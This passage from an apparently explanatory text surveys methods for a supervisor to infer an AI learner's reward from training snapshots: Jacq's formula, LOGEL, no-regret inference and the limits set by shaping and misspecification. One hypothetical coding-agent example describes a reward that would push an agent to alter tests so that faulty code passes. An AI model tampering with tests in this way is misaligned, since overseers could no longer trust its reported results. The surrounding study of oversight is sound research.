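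The overseer also has to allow for the learner's mistaken beliefs. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (2021) treats these as a second unknown, alongside the reward. Its algorithm estimates the true reward and the learner's initial beliefs, then samples ways those beliefs could have changed over time, and repeats the two steps.

### Inverting one step of learning

With many states, an action can be attractive because of its immediate reward or because of where it leads. Jacq and colleagues showed how to allow for this when the observer sees two consecutive policies, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$. Their learner is entropy-regularised, with weight $\lambda$ on its bonus for randomness. It first works out what each action is worth if it goes on following $\pi_1$:

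$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\left[Q(s',a') - \lambda \ln \pi_1(a'|s')\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that $\pi_1$ takes there. The learner then switches to a policy that favours the better actions, with $Z(s)$ making the probabilities add up to 1:

$$\pi_2(a|s) = \frac{\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)}{Z(s)}$$

Taking logarithms gives

$$\lambda \ln \pi_2(a|s) = Q(s,a) - \lambda \ln Z(s)$$

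The observer knows the left side. It differs from $Q$ only by an amount that depends on the state, and adding such an amount to $Q$ is equivalent to potential shaping of the reward. So $\lambda \ln \pi_2$ is exactly the Q-function that $\pi_1$ would have under some shaped version of the true reward. Call that version $\bar r$. The observer can put $\lambda \ln \pi_2$ in place of $Q$ in the first equation and solve for the reward:

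$$\bar r(s,a) = \lambda \ln \pi_2(a|s) + \lambda\gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot|s')\,\|\,\pi_2(\cdot|s'))\right]$$

This is the paper's Theorem 2. Its second term subtracts the discounted future value from $Q$, leaving the immediate reward. Under $\bar r$, following $\pi_1$ from state $s'$ has value $-\lambda$ times the divergence between the two policies at $s'$.

The two-state environment from the previous section, where $R$ is 1 for staying in B and 0 otherwise, is a small test case. Suppose the learner starts by choosing actions at random, with $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, and makes one update.

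| Move | True reward $R$ | Probability before | Probability after | Recovered reward $\bar r$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay in A | 0 | 50% | 39% | −0.92 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 50% | 61% | −0.27 |
| Stay in B | 1 | 50% | 81% | 0.01 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | 50% | 19% | −1.64 |

The recovered numbers are $R$ plus potential-based shaping, with a potential of about 9.21 at A and 9.92 at B, although they look very different from $R$. An agent trained on them in this environment would end up with the same policy as one trained on $R$.

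Watching the change does not remove the ambiguity due to shaping. Jacq and colleagues prove that an update of this kind is the same under any shaped version of the reward. A learner trained on $R'$, the reward for travelling to B, would go through the same policies as one trained on $R$, so a supervisor who saw every policy still couldn't tell which reward the programmers wrote. Watching the change therefore wouldn't help her prepare for when "go" stops working in A.

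Watching the policy change lets the overseer infer the reward sooner and with a weaker assumption. An entropy-regularised learner's finished policy also determines the reward up to shaping, but she can infer the reward from it only if she knows that the learner has finished. Two early snapshots give her the same information while the learner is still bad at its task.

As with a finished policy, she can learn more about the reward if she knows that it depends only on the state. She then looks for a state reward and a shaping term that add up to $\bar r$.

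### What the observer has to know

To use the formula, the observer needs both policies in full, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the entropy weight $\lambda$. The updates must also follow the assumed rule. A wrong entropy weight is the least serious mistake, because $\lambda$ multiplies the whole formula. If the true weight is 0.3 and she assumes 0.7, the rewards she calculates are 2.3 times too large but keep their proportions.

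A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment distorts the inferred reward. The supervisor can't detect the mistake from a single step, because the formula gives a reward that perfectly explains any pair of policies in which every action has nonzero probability, whatever the learner was really doing. With three or more snapshots, the supervisor can check whether the rewards inferred from successive steps differ only by shaping. If they differ in any other way, some assumption is wrong.

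Jacq and colleagues first tested the formula in a small deterministic grid world, where they gave the observer the learner's exact policies. The learner scored −19.7 when choosing at random and 0.72 after one update. The observer worked out the reward from that update, trained on that reward, and scored 5.68, the highest possible. A search for a state-only reward recovered the true one up to a small constant. This confirms the mathematics, but the learner followed the assumed rule exactly and the observer had all the information the formula requires.

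In a harder test, the observer saw sampled behaviour instead of exact policies. She looked for a single reward that explained all the updates, allowing each update to have its own shaping term. She assumed an entropy weight of 0.7 when the true value was 0.3. She assumed one learning rule for all four learners, although only one of them followed it.

| How the learner improved | Observer's score | Learner's best score | Updates observed |
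| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soft policy iteration (the assumed rule) | 4.68 ± 0.24 | 4.18 | 3 |
| Soft value iteration | 4.73 ± 0.61 | 3.59 | 20 |
| Q-learning | 3.65 ± 0.78 | 3.99 ± 0.88 | 50 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 3.95 ± 0.49 | 1.76 ± 2.64 | 10 |

The observer beat the learner in three cases and did slightly worse when the learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that updates its value estimates from individual experiences. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Jacq and colleagues conclude that their method is fairly insensitive to the learner's algorithm. However, the observer never got within 0.9 of the best possible score, even when the learner followed the rule the method assumes.

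They also tested the method on simulated robots that learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm. On a scale where 0 is the learner's first observed score and 1 is its last, the observer scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, it scored −0.99, far below the learner's first score. The researchers suggest that Hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarded.

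*Multi-Agent Learning from Learners* (Caliskan, Chini and Maghsudi, 2023) extended the approach to several agents learning at once. In its experiments, the recovered rewards correlated strongly and positively with the true ones.

Jacq and colleagues mostly judge a recovered reward by how well an agent performs when trained on it. This suits Bob, but a supervisor wants to know what the reward is, and the agent's good performance is weak evidence that she has identified it. An observer can even match a learner's whole course of improvement without inferring any reward.

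Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) showed this with language models in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*. They saved a small model's responses during 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate those responses in order, right and wrong alike, without access to the rewards. On four benchmarks, the copy stayed within about one percentage point of the original learner on average throughout training. When they trained on the responses in reverse order, the copy's score on a mathematics test rose from about 57% to 70% and then fell back to 57%. The copy acquired whatever habits the current batch showed, and the researchers didn't need to know why the original learner had acquired them.

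### Learners that follow a gradient

Many learners don't improve at every step. Most neural networks adjust their parameters $\theta$ slightly in the direction that seems to raise the expected return fastest, called the gradient, rather than jumping straight to a new policy calculated from $Q$. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) introduces LOGEL, a method that assumes the learner updates in this way.

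LOGEL requires the observer to describe the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as distance from the goal or energy used. The weights $\omega$ are the unknowns. Let $\psi(\theta)$ be the discounted total of each feature that the learner collects on average with parameters $\theta$. The expected return is then $\omega \cdot \psi(\theta)$, and if the learning rate is $\eta_t$, each update changes the parameters by

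$$\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \eta_t \nabla\psi_t\, \omega$$

Each column of the matrix $\nabla\psi_t$ shows how the parameters would have to move to collect more of one feature. Suppose there are two parameters and two features, the columns are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the parameters move by $(0.6, -0.3)$, the reward weights must be 3 and −3, so the learner gains from the first feature and loses from the second.

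With more parameters than features and some noise, no weights fit exactly. LOGEL chooses the ones that minimise the sum of the squared errors over all $m$ observed updates:

$$\hat\omega = \left(\sum_{t=1}^{m} \eta_t^2\, \nabla\psi_t^{\top} \nabla\psi_t\right)^{-1} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \eta_t\, \nabla\psi_t^{\top} \Delta_t$$

The formula works only if the matrix in the brackets has an inverse, and shaping can prevent this. Potential shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so it has no effect on the gradient. If some combination of the features amounts to shaping, the updates contain no information about its weight. In such cases, Ramponi and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for large weights, which picks out one of the rewards that fit.

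In practice, the observer has to estimate $\nabla\psi_t$ from samples of behaviour. Ramponi and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting error in the weights. The bound shrinks with the square root of the number of trajectories sampled from each policy, and grows when the features have effects on the gradient that are hard to tell apart. Watching more updates reduces only part of the bound. The rest comes from bias in the estimated gradients and shrinks only with more samples per policy.

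If the observer sees only behaviour, she first has to estimate each policy's parameters by training a copy of it. She may also have to estimate the learning rates, which LOGEL does by alternating between estimating them and estimating the reward weights. Doubling every reward weight while halving every learning rate produces the same updates, so she can't determine the scale of the reward.

The experiments began with a grid world of five coloured regions, whose reward weights were −3, −1, −5, 7 and 0. When the observer knew the policy parameters and had enough trajectories to estimate the gradient well, she could recover the weights from one update. With only five short trajectories per policy, she needed several updates. The bias described in the theory made no visible difference.

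Ramponi and colleagues then compared LOGEL with Jacq's method on four kinds of learner, using policies estimated from behaviour. LOGEL recovered the weights in every case, including the three learners that don't explicitly follow a gradient. Jacq's method failed with the gradient learner. It also needed more updates than LOGEL did when the learner used Q-learning or soft value iteration. On the simulated robots, LOGEL found a good reward for both Hopper and Reacher, although an agent trained on the Reacher reward learned slowly. Jacq's method failed on Hopper.

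The robot comparison favours LOGEL because the researchers gave it the features to use. For Hopper, these were the distance moved at each step and the effort spent, so LOGEL had only two weights to find, while Jacq's method had to fit a neural network. A supervisor who can't read the reward may not know which features to include. If a robot's reward penalises noise and she has no feature for noise, LOGEL will attribute the effect to something that varies with noise, such as speed. Ramponi and colleagues warn that badly chosen features could lead an observer to misunderstand an agent's intentions, which would be dangerous in autonomous driving.

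Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, represent the reward with a neural network instead of hand-picked features. Their observer sees only the learner's states and actions. A single trajectory is too short to reveal a policy, and the policy changes before the next one, so the method groups consecutive trajectories into bundles and treats each bundle as if one policy had produced it. It trains a copy of the policy for each bundle, then looks for a reward that would explain, by the gradient rule, how the parameters change from one copy to the next. The observer has to know the learning rate, which must be small.

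A larger bundle contains more data but mixes policies that differ more from one another. The paper's error bound includes both effects, so in principle there is a best bundle size. But the bound is too loose to help much in the paper's own experiments, which used bundles of 15 trajectories and a discount factor of 0.999. With those values, it exceeds 1, the largest possible error, unless successive policies differ by less than about two parts in 100,000.

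The method worked better than this bound suggests. The learner had to cross a 7-by-7 grid to reach a goal worth 20 points, losing between 2 and 5 points on other squares. Over 5,000 trajectories, the method located the goal and identified the squares on the best route. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 57.8, compared with 57.5 for the original learner. The estimates were least certain for squares the learner rarely visited. They also depended on a guess about the size of the learner's network. Guessing 8 or 24 hidden units worked as well as the correct 16, but guessing 32 lowered the score to 46.9. Sivakumar and colleagues could begin to see the shape of the reward from the first 750 trajectories, long before training ended.

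A separate line of work needs neither features nor a description of the environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) recovers the learner's expected return as a function of its parameters. The observer estimates each gradient from the difference between successive parameter values. She then runs her own random walk through the parameter space, which drifts in the direction of the learner's gradients at nearby points. The walk visits each region in proportion to the exponential of a constant times the return there, so the logarithm of the visit frequencies gives the return up to that constant, which is unknown because she doesn't know the learner's step size.

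This method relies on observations near the point of interest, but the learner may never pass close to it. In *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy and Snow (2026) use the random noise in the learner's movements to estimate the gradient at points it never visited. Their method needs second derivatives as well as gradients along the learner's path. *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics* (2023) provides guarantees for the earlier random-walk approach when the number of observations is limited.

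With these methods, the supervisor can learn which policies score well, but not which events earned the score. The methods also rely on learners that restart many times from random positions, which gives the observer gradients from across the parameter space. The supervisor of one large network usually sees only one run, which covers a tiny part of an enormous parameter space.

### What missed updates cost

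Jacq's formula requires consecutive policies, but a supervisor who checks occasionally may miss hundreds of updates between snapshots. The following calculation of what the supervisor loses by missing them does not come from any of the papers above.

Take a learner with a single state that multiplies each action's probability by $\exp(\eta r(a))$ at every update and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $k$ updates,

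$$\ln \frac{\pi_k(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = k\eta\, r(a) - c$$

where $c$ is the same for every action. Missing the updates in between does no harm, because it only multiplies the log-ratios by $k$.

Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, the learner starts with equal probabilities, and $\eta = 0.5$. After four updates, the probabilities are about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Dividing each by its starting value of 1/3 and taking logarithms gives 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31, which are 1 apart. Dividing these gaps by $k\eta = 2$ gives the correct reward differences of 0.5. A supervisor who thought there had been only one update would get differences of 2, so the scale would be wrong, but the ranking and proportions of the rewards would be right.

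With several states, the learner uses $Q$ in place of the immediate reward, and $Q$ depends on the policy it is following at the time. The log-ratio becomes a sum:

$$\ln \frac{\pi_k(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)} = \eta \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} Q_j(s,a) - c(s)$$

Each $Q_j$ belongs to a different policy, and the supervisor never saw most of those policies. Dividing by $k$ gives her the average of the Q-functions, which in general isn't the Q-function of any policy she knows, so she can't simply subtract the value of future rewards to find the immediate reward.

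The same problem affects Jacq's formula. In the two-state example, a second update raises the probability of leaving A from 61% to 67% and the probability of staying in B from 81% to 84%. Suppose the supervisor sees the random policy and then the policy after the second update, and assumes that only one update separates them. Up to shaping, the formula then gives a reward of 1.27 for staying in B and 0.27 for leaving it, but the true rewards are 1 and 0. She would conclude that the learner earns 0.27 just for being in B.

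The learner had already become better at staying in B before its second update, which made B more valuable to it. The formula assumes the learner still valued B as a random agent would, so it treats the extra value as reward. Shaping can't remove this error, and more data on the same two policies won't reduce it.

The supervisor could instead simulate all the missed updates and search for a reward that makes them turn the first snapshot into the second. She would need the complete learning rule and the number of updates. Ramponi and colleagues considered a similar method, fitting a whole sequence of updates at once, but rejected it as impractical because it requires derivatives of the return of increasingly high order. LOGEL can work across a gap if the policy changes so little that the gradient at the first snapshot approximates the gradients in between well.

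Judging each snapshot separately avoids the problem. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make no assumption about how an agent learns. They suppose that the observer has several imperfect policies and, for each one, a limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. Each policy rules out every reward under which its shortfall would exceed that limit. The remaining rewards form the feasible reward set, so adding a policy can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

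A new snapshot is sure to narrow the set of rewards that fit if it does something earlier ones didn't and still performs well enough. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1 over all combinations of state and action. Suppose the earlier snapshots visited 100 of these combinations, and the new one spends 10% of its time on others. A reward of 0.01 on each of those 100 combinations and zero elsewhere fits the earlier snapshots. Under that reward, the new snapshot falls short of the best possible performance by exactly $0.1/100 = 0.001$, so limiting its shortfall to less than 0.001 rules that reward out.

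If the policies vary enough and the limits are close to their true shortfalls, the set can shrink almost to the one an optimal policy would have given, even if none of the policies is nearly optimal. But a constant reward always remains in the set. The limits would also have to come from someone who can read the reward and tell the supervisor how well each snapshot performs. If that person sets a limit too low, the method may discard the true reward.

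### When the learner stops improving

If two consecutive policies are identical, the divergence in Jacq's formula is zero and the recovered reward is $\lambda \ln \pi$. This is one of the rewards that Cao and colleagues' formula gives for a finished policy, with the value function $v$ set to zero. Further snapshots will be copies of the same policy, so they can't narrow the answer. In LOGEL, a learner at its optimum has a gradient of zero, so its parameters stop changing. Ramponi and colleagues note that the method then cannot recover the learning rates. A weight vector of zero would also explain why the parameters don't change.

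Observing the policy becomes less informative even before the learner stops changing completely. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational learner with $\beta = 1$ chooses between two actions, and the supervisor's estimate of the probabilities could be wrong by up to half a percentage point. If she estimates a 50% probability for one action, the gap between the two Q-values is between −0.02 and 0.02, but if she estimates 99%, the gap could be anywhere from 4.2 to 5.3.

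*Learning from a Bandit Learner* analyses this problem for a broad class of bandit learners and uses only the rounds in which both the chosen option and the learner's favourite have a reasonable probability. Requiring a higher probability makes each estimate more reliable but leaves fewer usable rounds, and the fraction of usable rounds falls towards zero as the learner settles on one option. Observing the learner in batches, during which its policy stays fixed, gives better estimates of the probabilities. But with larger batches the learner updates less often, so there are fewer different policies to observe.

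A supervisor who can choose when to look should therefore take many of her snapshots early, while the policy is still changing. But very early behaviour can be too noisy to use. Jacq and colleagues skipped at least the first ten updates of their simulated robots, and Ramponi and colleagues did the same.

She should also not assume that a learner which has stopped changing has found the best policy. Engineers often reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, and a learner can get stuck in a mediocre policy that no small adjustment would improve. In either case the snapshots stop changing, and if she treats the last one as optimal, she will infer a reward that makes its remaining mistakes look optimal too.

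If a settled policy starts changing again, something in the training is probably different, possibly the reward. Krishnamurthy analyses how well an observer can track a reward that jumps at unknown times. The hardest case is when the reward changes about as fast as the observer's estimate can adapt.

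## What if the supervisor does not know how the learner learns?

Jacq's formula and LOGEL infer a learner's reward from its updates, so the observer has to know the rule that produced them. A supervisor outside the company may not know this rule, but she could still make the much weaker assumption that the learner eventually does well, however it learns.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues examine how far this assumption goes. They express it in terms of regret, which is the reward a learner has missed by not taking the best action every time. If there is a single state, the best action pays $R_{\text{best}}$ and the learner takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$, the regret is

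$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = T\,R_{\text{best}} - \big(R(a_1) + R(a_2) + \dots + R(a_T)\big)$$

A no-regret learner's regret, the total reward it has missed, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round goes to zero. If regret after $T$ rounds is $\sqrt{T}$, it is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000, and the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01. When there are several states, an early mistake can leave the learner in a worse one, so regret is measured against the best policy followed from the start.

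The other model is a Boltzmann-rational learner whose reward estimates improve over time. This is a stronger assumption, because such a learner keeps trying every action, including those it believes are bad.

The observer guesses the reward after every round, and there are several ways to grade the guesses. The most lenient asks how much reward she would lose by taking the action that looks best under her guess. A stricter one is the KL divergence between the two rewards' Boltzmann policies. The strictest looks at the largest error in any action's reward (or, with several states, its Q-value). In each case she succeeds if her average error goes to zero. The results are the same for one state and for many:

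| What the observer wants to find | From a no-regret learner | From a Boltzmann learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good actions | Possible | Open |
| The true reward's Boltzmann policy | Impossible | Open |
| The value of every action | Impossible | Possible |

### Good actions without a reward

An observer can find good actions by copying a no-regret learner. After each round, she guesses that the learner's last action has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. She therefore repeats the learner's choices one round late, and her regret is at most the learner's regret plus the regret from her first choice, which she makes with no information. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's regret is 100, hers is at most 101. With several states, she copies the last action the learner took in each state, and her first choice in each state can add to her regret.

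If the supervisor must give a single answer at the end, she can name the action that the learner took most often. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner must have taken that action at least 2,500 times. If its average reward were more than 0.04 below the best action's, those rounds alone would have reduced the learner's expected total reward by more than 100.

The observer has learned what to do without learning what the reward is. Her guessed rewards, 1 for the last action and 0 for the rest, only record that action.

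The supervisor can't do better in general, because a no-regret learner might take the best action from the first round and never try another. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove this with a learner that always takes the same action and two possible reward functions. One rewards every action equally, and the other rewards only the action the learner takes. The learner has zero regret under both, so however many rounds the supervisor watches, any guess must be wrong about at least one of them by at least half the distance between them.

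A coding agent shows why a supervisor would care. Here are two rewards that share a best action:

| Action | First reward | Second reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fix the fault | 1 | 1 |
| Report that it can't fix the fault | 0.5 | 0 |
| Change the test so that faulty code passes | 0 | 0.9 |

An agent that always fixes the fault has zero regret under both rewards. But if it met faults it couldn't fix, training on the second reward would push it towards tampering with the tests.

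This is a worst case, and real learners usually try some bad actions. But if a learner drops an action after two attempts, an observer who doesn't know the learning rule can't tell whether the action earned a very low reward or the learner is quick to drop any action.

A Boltzmann learner gives the observer more to work with. She can count how often it has taken each of its $k$ actions, turn the counts into frequencies $p(a)$, and estimate

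$$\hat R(a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln p(a) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{a'} \ln p(a')\right)$$

Subtracting the average logarithm makes the estimated rewards add up to zero. This is harmless because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the learner's choices. If $\beta = 1$ and the frequencies are 60%, 30% and 10%, the estimates are 0.83, 0.14 and −0.96. The counts include the learner's early mistakes, but these matter less as the learner makes more choices.

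The estimates are wrong partly because the counts are finite and partly because the learner was wrong about the rewards. If the learner's total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the error from counting grows only slightly faster, so the observer isn't much worse off than the learner. However, the bound on both errors is divided by the probability of the learner's rarest action. If that is one in a thousand, the bound is a thousand times larger. The guarantee also applies only after the learner has tried every action, which could take a long time if there are many.

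The proved result partly answers the entries marked "open", at least with one state. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the best action, so the result already gives the observer good actions in the long run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture better guarantees that don't depend on the rarest action's probability.

### Which rewards would make the learner look competent?

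A supervisor can't check whether a learner has low regret, because regret depends on the hidden reward. She can instead ask which rewards would give the learner low regret. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) did this for advertisers on Bing in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*.

The advertisers bid for places beside the search results and pay only when someone clicks. Microsoft sees the bids, clicks and payments but doesn't know what a click is worth to each advertiser. Economists had usually inferred this value by assuming that every advertiser bids as well as possible against the others. Nekipelov and colleagues instead assume only that each advertiser's average profit is at most some amount $\varepsilon$ below what the best fixed bid would have earned.

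For any alternative bid $b$, let $\Delta P(b)$ be the number of extra clicks it would have brought on average, and $\Delta C(b)$ the extra cost. The value of a click, $v$, then has to satisfy

$$v\,\Delta P(b) \le \Delta C(b) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose a higher bid would have brought an advertiser 20 more clicks a day for another $40. If the advertiser has no regret, it must value a click at $2 or less, because otherwise it would have gained by bidding more. If a lower bid would have meant 20 fewer clicks a day and saved $30, a click must be worth at least $1.50 to it. Allowing a regret of $10 a day widens the range to between $1 and $2.50.

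The rationalizable set, as Nekipelov and colleagues call it, contains every pair of $v$ and $\varepsilon$ that fits the data. A supervisor can also use it to check whether the advertiser was bidding well, which copying the advertiser's behaviour can't reveal. If no value of a click gives a small $\varepsilon$, the advertiser wasn't bidding well, whatever it wanted.

The study applied the method to a week of data from nine advertisers in one industry who changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. In a typical account, the bids on about 30% of the ads were consistent with some value per click and almost no regret. For the rest, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40% of the best achievable profit, which suggests that the advertisers were still learning how to bid for those ads. On average, the advertisers seemed to bid about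 60% of what a click was worth to them. Their true values were unknown, so the study shows that the method works on real data but not how accurate it is.

Without the assumption of perfect bidding, the error in the estimated set still shrinks with more data almost as fast as it does for a comparable method that makes the assumption.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because only one number in the advertiser's profit is unknown and the rest is a known sum of money. Microsoft can also calculate what other bids would have brought. A regulator of pricing algorithms who knew how much a firm would have sold at other prices could infer bounds on its costs in the same way. A supervisor of a warehouse robot would need to know part of its reward, such as the penalty for using energy, and what would have happened if the robot had acted differently.

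*Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) extends the approach to agents with several hidden values. It judges an estimate by the regret it leads to rather than by its distance from the rationalizable set, which returns to the more lenient aim of finding good actions.

With their feasible reward set, Kim and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole reward functions in environments with many states. The main difference is that they need someone to state a limit on the shortfall for each observed policy in advance, whereas Nekipelov and colleagues can try every limit and see what range of values each one allows. A supervisor could derive such a limit from the assumption of no regret only if she knew how quickly the learner's regret falls.

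Kim and colleagues also give a reason for keeping the whole feasible set rather than choosing the most likely reward. Methods that choose one tend to assign high reward to whatever the observed agents do often, including their mistakes. The paper constructs data for which the feasible set is arbitrarily close to the set an optimal agent would have given, while two standard methods, one based on likelihood and one on rankings, remain wrong by a fixed amount.

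### Reward or irrationality?

All these methods assume that the learner tends towards high reward. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show what happens without that assumption. They had humans in mind, whose behaviour reflects biases as well as wishes. They divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the agent's errors.

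An observer who knows the policy perfectly still has to guess both parts, and any reward at all will fit if she chooses the planner to match. Consider the robot that always turns left at the junction. Armstrong and Mindermann's three "degenerate" explanations would account for it as follows:

| Planner | Reward | Why the robot turns left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | Turning left is the best option |
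| Fully anti-rational | −1 for whatever the robot does, 0 for anything else | Turning left is the worst option, and it always picks the worst |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | It would turn left whatever the reward |

Moving the walls won't help, because each explanation can fit whatever the robot does next. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity that Amin and Singh remove with well-chosen environments. Anyone who acts on a guess also risks a large loss. Whatever policy she adopts, some reward that fits the behaviour would make her loss at least half the largest possible loss.

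Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the three degenerate ones, because they are all among the simplest available. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself. The degenerate explanations consist of little more than that program. The indifferent planner, for example, is the policy plus an instruction to ignore the reward.

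Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. Reversing the sign of the reward and making the planner seek low reward instead of high leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only a few symbols to the program. Both results hold in any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help.

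Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue this because a sensible explanation of a person's behaviour would have to specify so much. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the strength of this effect for each person and each product. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so knowing someone's behaviour isn't enough to identify the sensible explanation.

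The argument also applies to a series of snapshots. A training rule that increases a reward produces the same updates as a rule that decreases the reward's negative. A fixed script that ignores rewards could produce them too, much as Sheng and colleagues' copied language model improved without any reward. A supervisor could therefore watch every update and still be unable to rule out the opposite reward from the updates alone.

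### Ways out

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. The paper calls these normative assumptions and suggests looking for a small set of them that would let an observer infer the rest.

Many researchers have started from assumptions about the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, review models of agents that discount hyperbolically or dislike risk. They also report that Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data in a separate step but ran into serious practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues found in experiments that wrong models can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce these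 errors.

The supervisor can also use evidence other than behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which can lose only if Bob holds the two missing tens, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice stays in. She may want to win money and be judging her chances from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be judging from his confidence that he has the better hand.

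Alice makes the same choice in both cases, but for different reasons. If she were a program, an observer could inspect it to see whether it estimates the chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it stays in when that chance is high or low. This works only if the observer understands what the program's variables stand for. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and the numbers inside a neural network have no names.

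Someone supervising a machine also has an advantage over someone studying people. Even if she doesn't know the exact learning rule, she knows that engineers set up the training to increase a reward. She can therefore rule out the opposite reward, and the script that ignores rewards, as explanations of the machine's behaviour.

However, she learns from this only how the training reward relates to the updates, not how the trained network turns its own learned objective into actions. The agent that ran to the coin's old position might have been competently seeking that spot or incompetently seeking the coin. The training algorithm was the same either way, so she couldn't use it to tell which was true.

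### Models that are nearly right

In practice, a supervisor is more likely to have a slightly wrong model of the learner than none at all. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out which errors in her model still let her infer a usable reward. They assume she has unlimited data and finds a reward that perfectly explains the policy under her model, even though the learner works differently. They then ask whether her reward has the same best policies as the true one and, as a stricter test, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

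| What she assumes about the learner | Mistakes that leave the best policies right | Mistakes that leave the whole ranking right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It always acts optimally | None | None (the ranking is uncertain even without a mistake) |
| It is Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the learner tries every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong $\beta$ |
| It is entropy-regularised | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

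The Boltzmann model is the least sensitive to wrong assumptions about the learner. If a learner takes the best action 60% of the time in every state but spreads its other choices in a way the model doesn't predict, the supervisor will misjudge how bad the other actions are but still identify the best policy. A wrong $\beta$ is even less serious, since it affects only the scale of the inferred rewards.

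That tolerance doesn't extend to a learner in the middle of training, which may still prefer the wrong action in some states. The supervisor would mistake that action for the best one. She can also go wrong by confusing the two standard models of noisy behaviour. An entropy-regularised learner sometimes prefers an action that isn't optimal, because it leads to states where acting randomly loses little reward.

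None of the three models can guarantee the right answer if the supervisor has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. In their 2022 paper, Skalse and Abate supposed that values close to the true ones would give a reward with similar best policies. But in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that however small the mistake in the discount factor or the transitions, the inferred reward can be about 0.5 away from the true one. On their scale, 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and they consider 0.5 a very large error.

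The two-state environment shows how this happens. The true reward $R$ pays 1 for staying in B, and a perfect learner goes to B and stays there. Suppose that the learner's discount factor is 0.91 but the supervisor believes it is 0.9. One of the rewards that fits the behaviour under her belief is $R$ shaped with a potential of 0 at A and 200 at B:

| Move | True reward | Inferred reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
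| Stay in A | 0 | 0 |
| Go from A to B | 0 | 180 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −19 |
| Go from B to A | 0 | −200 |

With a discount factor of 0.9, staying in B forever is worth −190 under the inferred reward, while moving to A and staying there is worth −200, so the learner should stay in B. With the true factor of 0.91, staying in B is worth −211 and moving to A is still worth −200, so the real learner, if given the inferred reward, would move to A, the wrong state.

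Shaping terms calculated with the two discount factors differ by 0.01 times the potential of the next state. Here the difference is a penalty of 2 for every step that ends in B, which outweighs the true reward of 1. If the potential at B were 10 instead of 200, the penalty would be only 0.1 and the best policy would stay the same. A supervisor with reason to believe that the potentials were small would therefore have little to fear from this mistake, but she can't get that reason from the learner's behaviour.

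A mistake about the transition probabilities does similar damage. Suppose a robot crossing a wet floor slips 10% of the time, but the supervisor thinks it slips 11% of the time. If she sees that the robot doesn't care whether it crosses, she could infer that its reward is 890 for slipping and −110 for staying upright, because these average zero by her calculation. The true average is −10, so a robot with that reward would avoid the floor.

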